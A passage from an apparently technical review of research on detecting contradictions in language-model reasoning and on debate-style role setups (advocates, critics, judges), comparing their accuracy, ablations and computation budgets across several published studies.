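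Hegde instead tests the plan. A program reproduces the calculation in the trace, the tester changes one number in the question, and the program computes a new answer. The model then answers the altered question from scratch, and a mismatch between the two answers counts against the original trace. Of the 847 traces that Hegde could test this way, 31.6% were correct. Among the traces that passed, 60.6% were correct, which is a useful gain, but the test also rejected 45.5% of the correct traces.

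### Contradictions planted among rules

*LegalWiz* (2025) inserts contradictions into long, synthetic legal documents, so people don't have to find them first. The best balance of precision and recall came from pairing a language model with a classifier trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another. Contradictions between separate documents remained difficult to detect.

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, plant a contradiction that no comparison of two sentences can reveal. In simplified form, a prompt contains these statements:

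- If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F.
- A is true.
- C is false.

The question is whether F is true. A and the first two rules imply C, which the last statement denies, so these four statements form a minimal inconsistent set. The researchers had the last statement deny C rather than F so that a model couldn't find the conflict by matching words in the question. The real prompts use meaningless strings as names and add between 1 and 128 irrelevant rules. The denial comes either first or last. A model must answer True, False or Indeterminate, and only Indeterminate is correct.

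The test covered sixteen open-weight models and no frontier models. Seven were instruction-tuned models with up to 27 billion parameters, which answer directly. Six of them never gave the correct label, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, gave it once in 320 attempts. They usually followed the chain through to F and answered True. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%, with gpt-oss-20b among the best.

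The effect of the denial's position varied by model. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 90% when the denial came last and 55% when it came first. Two larger reasoning models did better when the denial came first, and gpt-oss-20b did about equally well either way. Each position was tested with 20 prompts, so differences between individual models are uncertain.

A score of zero probably understates the instruction-tuned models' ability to detect contradictions. The prompt did not include an instruction to answer Indeterminate if the rules conflicted, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so True is a defensible answer. The scoring also considers only the final label, so a model that noticed the conflict but answered True would count as having missed it. The instruction-tuned models were also limited to 128 tokens of output, while the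 reasoning models had thousands to work through the chain.

Islam and colleagues contrast these scores with near-perfect results on consistent chains of up to 128 steps. The correct answer to every consistent prompt was True, so a model that always answered True would get full marks on them and zero on the contradictions. That is close to what the instruction-tuned models did. The contrast would be more informative if the correct answer to some consistent prompts were False or Indeterminate.

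### A false statement in court

Current frontier models are better at detecting a planted error when they can check it against a reliable record. For *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a court task from 120 US Supreme Court cases. A model acting as judge received the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments, then wrote a ruling. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's excerpts, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the case record correct. They ran each case twice, once with the false statement on the winning side and once with it on the losing side. Judges adopted the false statement almost equally often in both versions.

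Eight models judged every case under two prompts. One gave only the role and the task. The other added six duties, including an instruction to evaluate arguments by legal merit and the evidence in the record. Across both prompts, judges repeated the false statement as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. An AI scorer sorted the rulings into four groups:

| What the ruling does | Role and task only | With duties added |
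|---|---|---|
| Repeats the false statement as fact | 3% | 3% |
| Names the error and rejects it | 9% | 25% |
| States the true fact without mentioning the error | 86% | 70% |
| Doesn't address the point | 2% | 3% |

Most rulings therefore avoided the error without any sign that the judge had noticed it. Every judge had to begin with the procedural history, including the lower court's decision. A model could copy that from the record without comparing it with counsel's version. It could also remember the case, since Supreme Court decisions are public and widely discussed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the low adoption rate doesn't show that the judges checked anything.

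Openly correcting a false statement helps reduce contradictions because it lets readers trace which other claims depended on it. A ruling that only states the true fact leaves the reader to discover that counsel was wrong. The judge may also accept another part of counsel's argument without realising that it depends on the false statement.

The list of duties raised open correction without lowering adoption, and its effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5 corrected the error in 53% of rulings without the duties and 84% with them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 10% to 47%, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B hardly ever corrected it under either prompt. The scoring adds some uncertainty, because three people labelled a sample of 100 rulings and their majority confirmed only five of the 15 adoptions that the AI scorer found in it. Under the majority's labels, the duties still raised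 correction by about 15 percentage points, but one annotator, who counted far more rulings as corrections, found almost no gain. A simpler scorer that searched for the false wording would have reported 396 adoptions, mainly because many rulings quoted the error to reject it.

The same models were much less reliable when they had to weigh opinions. In another of Xie and colleagues' tasks, models decided whether to accept research papers after reading three vague reviews on one side and one specific review on the other. The vague reviews always opposed the conference's actual decision. Without a list of duties, models sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, compared with 31% when they read the paper without the reviews. The judge in an internal debate often has to weigh two arguments in the same way, with no authoritative record to consult.

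### Detectors that read only the answers

Some detectors sample several reasoning traces for the same question and treat disagreement among them as a warning, without examining the logic of any trace. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answers. They collected ten traces per question and made two altered versions. In one, they replaced every final answer with the correct one, in identical wording. In the other, they deleted the steps that announced an answer. They kept the original labels, so a trace that had ended in a wrong answer still counted as wrong. A detector that relied on the reasoning should have performed about as well on the altered traces as on the originals.

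Across four benchmarks and five models, two detectors scored exactly 50% whenever the final answers were made identical. One counts how often an answer recurs, and the other, based on semantic entropy, groups responses by meaning. This follows from their design, since identical answers leave no disagreement to measure. When the statements of the final answer were deleted instead, the semantic detector reached an AUC of up to 79.7% on mathematics problems, probably because the remaining steps still revealed which answer each trace favoured.

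RACE, a detector designed to compare reasoning paths as well as answers, was also unstable. On a task of tracking swapped objects, its AUC for one model was 76.2% with uniform correct answers and 54.7% with the announcements deleted. On graduate-level science questions, its AUC for the same model was 24.3% and 59.0%, respectively. The 24.3% means RACE usually gave correct traces higher suspicion scores than incorrect ones.

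Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't use the answer and looks for signs of unsettled reasoning, such as increasing hedging, uneven step lengths and different vocabulary across samples. Its scores ranged from 44.6% to 84.1% but barely changed between the two tests in most settings. It doesn't check whether any step is valid. The researchers describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a detector can pass both without checking the argument.

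A judge role can trust whichever answer most of the other roles support instead of checking the reasoning. If those roles share an error, their agreement will make a wrong answer look safe. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a judge that reads solutions one at a time relies on the answer in a similar way. The test uses an unedited copy and four damaged copies of each of 720 solutions. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the correct answer, and another changes only the answer, for example by swapping two digits. A judge that accepts solutions with missing reasoning as readily as unedited ones is relying on the answer.

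### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, because few pairs of claims in a trace conflict. A trace with about 45 claims has roughly 1,000 pairs. Suppose 20 of these pairs conflict, and a detector finds 90% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. It flags 18 of the 20 conflicts and 49 of the 980 consistent pairs, so its precision is 18/67, or 27%.

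The same detector looks far better on a collection in which conflicts are common:

| Conflicts per 1,000 pairs | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 180 | 162 | 41 | 80% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Precision measured on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on real traces. In Hegde's study, most of the tested traces were wrong. Assuming every trace either passed or failed, about 80% of those that failed were wrong, even though the test rejected nearly half of the correct traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports the opposite case, with a detector designed to miss as few reasoning errors as possible. On two traces, the detector found every error, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were right.

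A judge that acted on all 67 alarms in the example would make 49 needless changes and still miss two conflicts. For nine in ten alarms to be correct without losing any true ones, the detector could wrongly flag only two of the 980 consistent pairs. Checking the flagged pairs a second time could make the alarms much more reliable. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 16 true alarms and two or three false ones would remain, so 87% would be correct. If it repeated half of the first check's false alarms, only 40% would be correct. The 40% figure is more realistic for an internal debate, where the same model may perform both checks.

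The harm a false alarm does depends on what the judge does next. Mündler and colleagues had the model delete the disputed detail, so that the sentence about Freeman said only that he was born in the United States. When ChatGPT revised its own text this way, it removed 89.5% of the contradictions with no net loss of informative sentences. This works for descriptions, where a needless deletion removes one fact. A calculation usually can't continue without the disputed number, so the judge has to decide which claim is right, and a false alarm may lead it to replace a correct value. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma responded too strongly to contrary advice, which suggests that this risk is real.

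Adversarial roles make the problem worse. If the prosecutor must always object and the defender is right on 90% of questions, nine in ten objections target correct answers, and the judge learns nothing from the fact that the prosecutor objected. A more useful rule would require the prosecutor to quote the conflicting claims and explain why they can't all be true, and would change the answer only if the judge could confirm the conflict from the quoted text. This rule would still miss the consistent but mistaken plans that Hegde describes.

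## Experiments that assign prosecution, defence and judge roles

A prosecutor's arguments may help the judge decide even when the prosecutor has to object to every answer. Several groups have tested this by comparing opposed roles with a model that answers alone. They nearly always measured whether the final answer was right. Researchers rarely count contradictions in the model's own reasoning, even when they claim to make reasoning more consistent.

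### A strong judge and two weaker advocates

Judgment-of-Thought, Park and colleagues' method, most closely resembles a courtroom. As in the circle puzzle described earlier, a lawyer argues for True and a prosecutor for False over three rounds, and the judge gives both sides feedback before making the final ruling. GPT-3.5-turbo played both advocates, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, was the judge. *L-MAD* (2026) assigns similar roles for Japanese civil law, where one lawyer must prove that a premise entails a conclusion under the Civil Code and another that it doesn't.

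Park and colleagues tested their method on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and on five two-answer tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier models did no better than the average person. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Task | GPT-4o, chain of thought | GPT-4o, vote of three | Judgment-of-Thought | Without prosecutor | Without lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
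| Boolean Expressions | 84% | 87% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Causal Judgment | 63% | 67% | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Navigate | 63% | 64% | 88% | 72% | 65% |
| Web of Lies | 44% | 51% | 90% | 69% | 64% |
| Formal Fallacies | 61% | 57% | 77% | 65% | 68% |
| Winogrande | 82% | 82% | 89% | 85% | 82% |

The largest gain was on Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. For example, if Ann lies, Bob says Ann tells the truth, and Cal says Bob lies, then Cal tells the truth because Bob's statement is false. Checking each person takes one easy step, so a model that writes out the steps should rarely fail.

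Park and colleagues list logical consistency among the method's strengths and argue that comparing opposed views makes contradictory outputs less likely. They measured only the accuracy and F1 of the final answers, so their results can't confirm the claim about contradictions.

The last two columns of the table are weaker evidence that both advocates matter than they appear, because removing one leaves the judge with a one-sided case that could mislead it. The F1 scores suggest that this happened. On Causal Judgment, accuracy was 68% whichever advocate was missing, but F1 was 0.70 when only the lawyer spoke and 0.53 when only the prosecutor did. Those figures imply that the judge correctly ruled "yes" on about 37% of all questions in the lawyer's version and about 18% in the prosecutor's. Web of Lies and Formal Fallacies show a similar tilt towards whoever was speaking, though Navigate doesn't.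 Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from the lone advocate misleading the judge, and removing both advocates would be a fairer test of whether debate helps.

Extra rounds added little on the tasks with the largest gains. Accuracy on Web of Lies and Navigate was 87% after one round, and 90% and 88% respectively after three. Extra rounds helped more on Causal Judgment, which rose from 65% to 74%, and on Formal Fallacies, which rose from 70% to 77%. When the researchers kept three rounds but removed the judge's feedback, accuracy on four of the six tasks was the same as after one round, so the advocates' replies to each other seem to have contributed little on their own.

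### A baseline below chance

Each Web of Lies question has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists Web of Lies, Navigate and Formal Fallacies as having 250 questions each, with two options per question. GPT-4o scored 44% on Web of Lies with chain of thought, which is worse than guessing, so the 46-point gain over that baseline needs an explanation before anyone credits it to debate.

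Published scores on these tasks make the baseline look even stranger. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that language models were already close to 100% on Web of Lies by October 2022, well before GPT-4o existed, and includes a harder version for that reason. *Orca* (2023) reports that GPT-4 without any chain of thought scored 49.6% on Web of Lies, 68.8% on Navigate and 64.4% on Formal Fallacies. In Park and colleagues' test, the newer GPT-4o scored three to six points lower on each, even though it was prompted to reason step by step. On Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument follows from its premises, *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) reports 100% for a model reasoning in ordinary text, compared with 77% for Judgment-of-Thought.

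Some of the high published scores may reflect leaked test questions, a concern that *LiveBench* and *Orca* both mention about GPT-4. But leaks would raise a baseline, so they wouldn't explain one that is below chance.

The most likely explanation is that the baseline prompts didn't get the models to work through the problems usefully. Navigate asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. When GPT-3.5 took a majority vote on it, accuracy was 56% but F1 was 0.00, so the vote almost never correctly gave the positive answer. A model that was following the moves would sometimes have got those cases right. Park and colleagues also used examples written by a model in their few-shot, chain-of-thought and voting prompts, and mistakes in those examples could have misled the model. Such mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o scored only 54% on Web of Lies with no examples.

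GPT-3.5 alone scored between 44% and 51% on Web of Lies, so its arguments can't have been a reliable guide to the right answer. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the question and was prompted to analyse it thoroughly before ruling. Most of the gain probably came from GPT-4o finally working through the puzzle. Park and colleagues could have checked this by giving GPT-4o the judge's prompt without any advocates, but they didn't. They also didn't have either model play all three roles.

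The results with two small Claude models also suggest that opposed roles are not enough to solve these puzzles. With these models, Judgment-of-Thought scored only 58% on Web of Lies, one point above the rival debate method adapted from Khan and colleagues. It had clear leads on other tasks, such as Formal Fallacies, where it scored 71% against 60% for the best alternative.

The comparison with voting also gave the methods unequal amounts of computation. Park and colleagues set the number of samples or rounds to three for each method, but three rounds of debate take nine calls, while a vote among three samples takes only three. They left voting out of the Claude tests because of the computation it requires, although their own method requires more.

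### One model in every role

*Debate-of-Thoughts* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for every role, so the roles aren't split between unequal models. It addresses knowledge conflict, where documents disagree with each other or with the model's memory. The experiments measure whether the final answer is correct in these cases, but they don't count contradictions in the model's own reasoning.

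Their main example is a question about the official men's marathon record. One document gives Eliud Kipchoge's 2:01:09 from 2022, another gives his 1:59:40 from a special event in 2019, and a third gives Kelvin Kiptum's 2:00:35 from 2023. The model first turns the conflict into one to four candidate answers, each tied to a source.

For each candidate, the model then argues as proponent and as critic. The critic's prompt requires it to give evidence from another document or from the model's own knowledge, rather than simply deny what the proponent has written. This is useful because it stops the two roles from rephrasing each other. In the example, the critic objects that the 1:59:40 run was unofficial and that the 2:01:09 record was out of date by 2023. Its only objections to Kiptum's time are that a single source supports it and that the model's own knowledge has Kipchoge as the record holder.

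Finally, the model acts as judge and scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on three criteria: how well the documents support it, how consistent the argument is, and how reliable the source is. The candidate with the highest total wins:

total = evidence + logic + source

If no candidate scores at least 0.6, the output is "uncertain". The total can be as high as 3, so the threshold makes sense only if it applies to an average or overall score, as the judge's prompt implies.

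Adding the scores can let contradictory arguments pass. Suppose an answer gets 0.9 for evidence, 0.3 for logic and 0.7 for source. Its average is 0.63, so it passes, even though the prompt reserves logic scores as low as 0.3 for arguments that the critic has contradicted or that have similarly serious faults. A minimum logic score would prevent good quotations from making up for an inconsistent argument.

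Li and colleagues tested two versions. The prompted version runs the three stages as successive calls to an ordinary model. For the fine-tuned version, larger models wrote debates on the training questions, and the researchers kept those that ended in correct answers and trained a smaller model on them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in percent, with simple averages in the last column:

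| Method | Unanswerable | Inconsistent | Counterfactual | MuSiQue | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 67.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 70.5 | 67.0 |
| Majority vote of five | 70.5 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 60.7 | 73.4 | 67.0 |
| FaithfulRAG | 70.3 | 83.6 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| Prompted debate | 79.4 | 87.0 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 81.9 | 79.5 |
| Fine-tuned debate | 82.8 | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 85.3 | 82.4 |
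| Fine-tuned, debate removed | 74.3 | 76.9 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuned, critic removed | 72.4 | 75.1 | 62.1 | 63.8 | 73.5 | 69.4 |

In the "unanswerable" set the documents lack the needed information, and in the "inconsistent" set they contradict each other. For MuSiQue and SQuAD, the researchers placed a false passage next to the true one. FaithfulRAG, an earlier method, has the model write down what it already knows, compare that with the documents and reason about the differences. It achieved much of the prompted debate's improvement over chain of thought without opposing roles, scoring about four points lower than the debate on average.

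The voting result makes sense for this kind of question. A false passage can mislead most of the samples in the same way, so taking more samples doesn't help. A method that requires an argument for every candidate answer at least keeps the true answer under consideration.

The "counterfactual" column is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a model keeps to common sense when a document contradicts it. But with no document, Qwen3-8B scored 33.7% on these grade-school science questions and Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.2%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Such low scores suggest that the answer key follows the altered document. If so, a higher score means the model more often accepted the false text instead of rejecting it.

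A separate test with only the false passage is more informative. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% when it read the false passage without debate, 32.8% with the debate, and 33.1% with no passage. The debate kept the false passage from lowering the score much, but it couldn't supply answers the model didn't know. With both passages, the fine-tuned debate scored 75.6%, compared with 59.6% for the plain model and 82.7% for the plain model given only the true passage. The debate recovered about two-thirds of the points lost to the false passage.

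### What the critic and the training contribute

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised its score by 2.1 to 3.4 points over prompting. The tuned model had an advantage, though, because the researchers trained it on more than 9,000 questions from the same five sets they used for testing. They kept the test questions separate, but the model could still learn what kinds of false passage to expect and when the benchmark rewards declining to answer. Training another copy on the same questions with only the correct answers would show how much the tuned model learned from the debates.

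Removing the critic lowered scores by 13.0 points on average, while removing the whole debate lowered them by 10.7, so a proponent with no opponent was worse than no debate. Li and colleagues suggest that, without a critic, the proponent's arguments reinforce the model's first hypothesis. The 2.3-point difference comes from a single run, but it was in the same direction on all five sets. Removing the judge's scoring lowered scores by only 3.7 points, so the objections seem to matter more than the scoring.

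These ablations all used the fine-tuned model. If the researchers removed the critic without retraining the model, part of the drop in performance could come from the unfamiliar format. The result would be stronger if it also held for the prompted version.

Li and colleagues compared the amount of text each method produced. On MuSiQue, the prompted debate averaged 294 output tokens per question and chain of thought averaged 311, while the debate was 12.8 points more accurate with Llama-3.1-8B. The output budgets were therefore nearly equal, but the comparison leaves out input, and the debate prompts include the documents again at each of the three stages, along with the text from earlier stages. The figure of 294 is also surprisingly low for a process that involves writing several candidates, arguing both sides of each and scoring them. The researchers gave no token count for the vote of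 five, but five samples of 311 tokens would total about 1,550. On that estimate, voting used about five times as much output as debate and still did worse, which is better support for debate than anything in the Judgment-of-Thought results.

The tuned model averaged 133 tokens on MuSiQue, close to the 116 for a plain answer. Li and colleagues explain that the model has learned the procedure and no longer has to write out the debate. Shorter answers save money, but they give an overseer little argument to inspect, which weakens the paper's claim that the method makes decisions transparent.

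### A defence for every answer

Judgment-of-Thought assigns an advocate to each side of a true-or-false question. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs*, extend this to questions with several options. They tell the model that each answer in turn is correct and ask it to explain why. A critic attacks each justification, the defender replies once, and a judge reads all the exchanges and chooses an answer.

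The answers are fixed in advance because a model may never consider the right one by itself. Fang and colleagues counted how often this kind of overconfidence was behind GPT-3.5's wrong answers. When the answer was chosen by a vote among seven samples, six of them had agreed on the same wrong answer in about 40% of the errors. For three other methods, including the debate of Du and colleagues, more than half of the errors occurred when all the initial answers were wrong in the same way or when the model kept a wrong first answer.

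Across five test sets on fact-checking, reading and common sense, the method scored only 1.0 to 2.8 points above the best alternative. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 79.3% and majority voting scored 77.3%, a difference of six questions out of 300. The method scored higher on all five sets, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but none of the gains is convincing on its own. Fang and colleagues measured only final answers.

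Their tests of the separate parts are more useful. When the judge read the justifications without any criticism of them, accuracy on CosmosQA, a reading test, fell from 82.7% to 76.3%, below the 78.3% for ordinary chain of thought. This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they removed the critic. A model can write a plausible case for almost any answer, and the judge finds it harder to decide when no one challenges those cases.

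Fang and colleagues also looked at how often defenders changed their position despite instructions not to. On a fact-checking set, the defender of the false answer did so in over a third of cases after one round of criticism. The defender of the true answer did so about ten percentage points less often. Criticism therefore works somewhat better against false answers, but it also leads defenders to abandon many true ones. When both defenders held firm, the judge chose correctly about twice as often as wrongly.

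Accuracy fell as the number of debate rounds increased, possibly because the roles drifted from their assigned positions back to the model's own bias. It also fell when the judge had to consider more false answers. Judgment-of-Thought, however, improved slightly with more rounds, so the best number of rounds probably depends on the task and the judge.

Counterfactual debate used an average of 2,468 tokens per question on CommonsenseQA, close to the 2,767 used by the debate method of Du and colleagues. The vote of seven samples used only 723, or about 103 per sample, so a vote of about 24 samples would have used as many tokens as one counterfactual debate. Fang and colleagues didn't test a vote of that size.

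### A lawyer that moves the verdict

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* describes a system in which the opposing role is meant to correct a known bias. Models that predict criminal verdicts usually learn from court judgments, which tend to present the facts from the prosecution's side. The model considers in turn whether the act meets the definition of an offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the accused was responsible. At each stage it makes a provisional judgment, reads a defence lawyer's objection and decides again. A successful defence at any stage ends the case with an acquittal.

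With Qwen-2.5-7B on one set of cases, adding the lawyer cut the share of innocent defendants found guilty from 53.2% to 10.7%, but raised the share of guilty defendants acquitted from 3.9% to 33.9%. With both errors weighted equally, the average error rate fell much less, from 28.6% to 22.3%.

On another set, removing only the lawyer from the complete system raised the false conviction rate from 23.2% to 38.8% and lowered the false acquittal rate from 21.6% to 2.0%. The average error was 20.4% without the lawyer and 22.4% with it, so the lawyer made the verdicts more lenient but not more accurate. The researchers similarly call the lawyer "a counterweight rather than a reasoning enhancer". They defend the trade-off on the principle that a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal. That principle is reasonable in criminal law, but it doesn't apply to a mathematics problem, where neither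 kind of mistake is worse than the other.

The wording of the role strongly affected the verdicts. When an ordinary critic replaced the lawyer, the model convicted 56.4% of innocent defendants and acquitted only 2.0% of guilty ones. A gentler lawyer produced results between those of the critic and the original lawyer. A model already trained to recognise innocence acquitted 99.6% of guilty defendants when the lawyer was added. An adversarial role shifts a model's answers in the direction its instructions specify, so it helps only if the model's errors are mostly in the opposite direction.

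The effect also depended on the model. On a set of real Korean cases, the lawyer cut the wrongful conviction rate from 84.5% to 16.7% with Qwen, but barely changed it with GPT-4.1 mini (59.7% to 58.5%). With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 36.7% to 46.4%.

### A critic inside a single text

All these methods call a model separately for each role. *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) puts two roles in one continuous text. The model analyses the question and writes a tentative answer as a helpful assistant, then becomes a critical evaluator and writes the final answer, so there is no separate judge. The researchers gave the critic legal, ethical or psychological principles to apply, or just told it to reflect. They compared the tentative and final answers of six models but, like the other researchers, did not count contradictions.

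The psychological critic, which looks for cognitive bias and overconfidence, raised accuracy on one test and lowered it on another with Gemma 3 27B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 73.2%. The critic corrected 75 answers and made 25 correct ones wrong. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.9%. The critic corrected 59 answers and made 126 correct ones wrong, 122 of them by changing the answer to "cannot be determined".

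One BBQ question describes two neighbours, an unemployed person with low vision and an engineer with glasses who works for a technology company, and asks which one is a developer. In the researchers' example, one model first chose the engineer. The critic then objected that not all engineers are developers and changed the answer to "cannot be determined". The objection is true, but the evidence still favours the engineer. A critic that abandons a conclusion whenever its proof has a gap will do well on questions designed to catch false beliefs but badly on those that require ordinary inference.

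A critic can also invent a fact and use it to replace a right answer with a wrong one, as happens in the researchers' example of a successful correction. The question asks for the most recent US president who had not been *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. The model first answered Gerald Ford. The critic claimed that Ford had won in 1974 and that Donald Trump had not been selected in 2020, and changed the answer to Trump. But *Time* never chose Ford. It chose King Faisal of Saudi Arabia for 1974 and Trump for 2016. Li-Chen and colleagues present this as careful verification, so even people who study these systems can mistake a confident objection for a sound one.

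Comparing tentative and final answers within one text can also mislead, because the model reads the instructions for both roles before it writes anything, so the critic's instructions can affect the first answer. Gemma's tentative accuracy on BBQ was 93.1% when the critic was told only to reflect and 90.0% when it was told to look for psychological bias. The effect was larger in a test with harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3's tentative replies were harmful in 31.7% of cases with simple reflection and 73.1% with the ethical critic. The final rates were 25.5% and 9.1% respectively, so the ethical critic did help, but much of its apparent 64-point improvement came from the more harmful tentative replies.

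### Attempts to assess the reasoning

A few researchers evaluated more than the final answer. Li and colleagues asked three specialists from their own institution to rate 100 debate transcripts, and on average 93% of the transcripts received at least four points out of five for clarity and coherence. The specialists didn't rate ordinary reasoning traces for comparison, so the result doesn't show that debate made the reasoning more coherent. The specialists' scores for evidence, logic and source agreed well with the AI judge's (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Li and colleagues used the logic score only to choose an answer, although comparing it across methods would have given a rough measure of consistency.

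In the criminal cases, the researchers also checked whether the system gave the right legal ground for its verdict. An acquittal for self-defence, for example, rests on different reasoning from an acquittal for lack of intent. With Qwen on the first set of cases, F1 on this measure rose from 0.39 to 0.82 when they added the lawyer. The measure compares the system's answers with an answer key and doesn't test whether its claims contradict each other.

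*The Confident Liar* (2026) describes a more direct approach. A separate model receives each debater's instructions, the task and the debater's response, and scores the response partly on whether explicit steps connect the evidence to the conclusion. Because the model scores each response separately, a debater could score well in two rounds even if it contradicted itself between them.

To count unresolved contradictions, a scorer would need to follow one role through the whole exchange. The judge in Judgment-of-Thought is suitable because it issues three rulings on every question, each with written reasons. The scorer could count how often the judge reverses itself without explaining what was wrong with its earlier ruling, and how often it accepts a claim in one round that it rejected in another. Testing whether the advocates reduce these conflicts would require the same judge to write three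 rulings without the advocates.

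## Role structures compared with other uses of the same computation

Three copies of a model that debate for two rounds make six calls to it. Comparing the result with a single call doesn't show whether the debate helped or whether any six calls would have done as well. A majority vote among several answers from one model uses the extra calls without assigning roles. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models that debated for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 percentage points on school mathematics and by 6.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but they had no lead over a majority vote among nine samples.

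### Ways to match a budget

The nine-sample vote used the same number of model calls as the debate and wrote about as much text. But the debaters also reread each other's messages in every round, so the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) for reading and writing combined. A vote would have needed about 30 samples to use as many tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for sizing the vote. Suppose one sample takes c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. In a debate with K agents and T rounds, each agent reads the prompt in every round and, after the first, the K − 1 answers that the others have just written. The debate then uses as many tokens as k samples, where

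k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, and r = ℓ/(c + ℓ)

With three agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 1/2 and k is 6 + 3 = 9. A fair comparison therefore gives the vote nine samples, although the debate makes only six calls. If the agents reread the whole history each time, the computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.

Models read faster than they write, however, because they take in a prompt all at once but write one token at a time. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches methods by estimated running time. For the model and hardware it assumes, the paper estimates that writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one. Rereading thus adds very little to a debate's estimated running time, even though every reread token counts in full toward a token budget.

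Computation can also be measured in money, reasoning tokens or calls to outside tools, and no comparison can equalise all of these. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-sided rule. A debate gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource, and the gain doesn't count if any baseline did as well using no more of that resource. In an audit of nine published studies, a multi-agent system beat a single call in 123 comparisons. In 53 of them, the lead vanished or reversed when the baseline could take several samples.

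Whichever unit researchers choose, they also have to count hidden reasoning and messages between agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts both toward the same enforced limit, so a team can't use too much computation on one task and make up for it by using less on another.

### The Tribunal study

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to use more computation to check a claim: a larger model, a vote of five, and a set of roles they call a Tribunal. They included the vote because most of debate's benefit had appeared to come from voting in earlier experiments.

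The researchers took 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by professional fact-checkers. Annotators had already written relevant questions and answers for each claim, and the researchers mixed these with passages written for other claims on related topics. Every method read the same packet for a given claim, usually eight passages, and none could search for more, so assigning roles could change how the evidence was judged but could not add new information. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

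In a Tribunal hearing, an Advocate and a Challenger each read the claim and the passages and propose findings. A finding is one or more exact quotations plus a statement of whether they support or refute the claim. The Advocate looks for the strongest case and the Challenger for counterevidence and missing qualifications, but each may take either side. Their prompt forbids inventing opposition, whereas Judgment-of-Thought makes objections compulsory. Neither reads the other's findings, so the hearing has no rebuttals.

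Ordinary code then discards any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the passage it cites. An Auditor receives the remaining quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they were meant to show, and decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither. The code admits a finding only if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's. Hiding the proposer's reading is sensible because an Auditor that could see it might simply agree.

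The code also derives the verdict. It returns "supported" if all the admitted findings support the claim, "refuted" if they all refute it, and "conflicting evidence" if there are findings on both sides. If the code admits no findings, the hearing abstains. Pavlíček and colleagues call a definite verdict with its findings a certificate. A fourth role writes an explanation but can't change the verdict. This rules out one kind of internal contradiction, in which the verdict doesn't follow from its findings, but the findings can still be wrong.

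The researchers also tried using certificates to correct a single judge. If the hearing produced a certificate, its verdict replaced the judge's. Otherwise, the judge's verdict stood. In the results below, 9B and 27B are versions of Qwen 3.5 with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
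| 9B Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, corrected by 9B certificates | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| 27B Tribunal alone | 156 | 16,709 | 299 |

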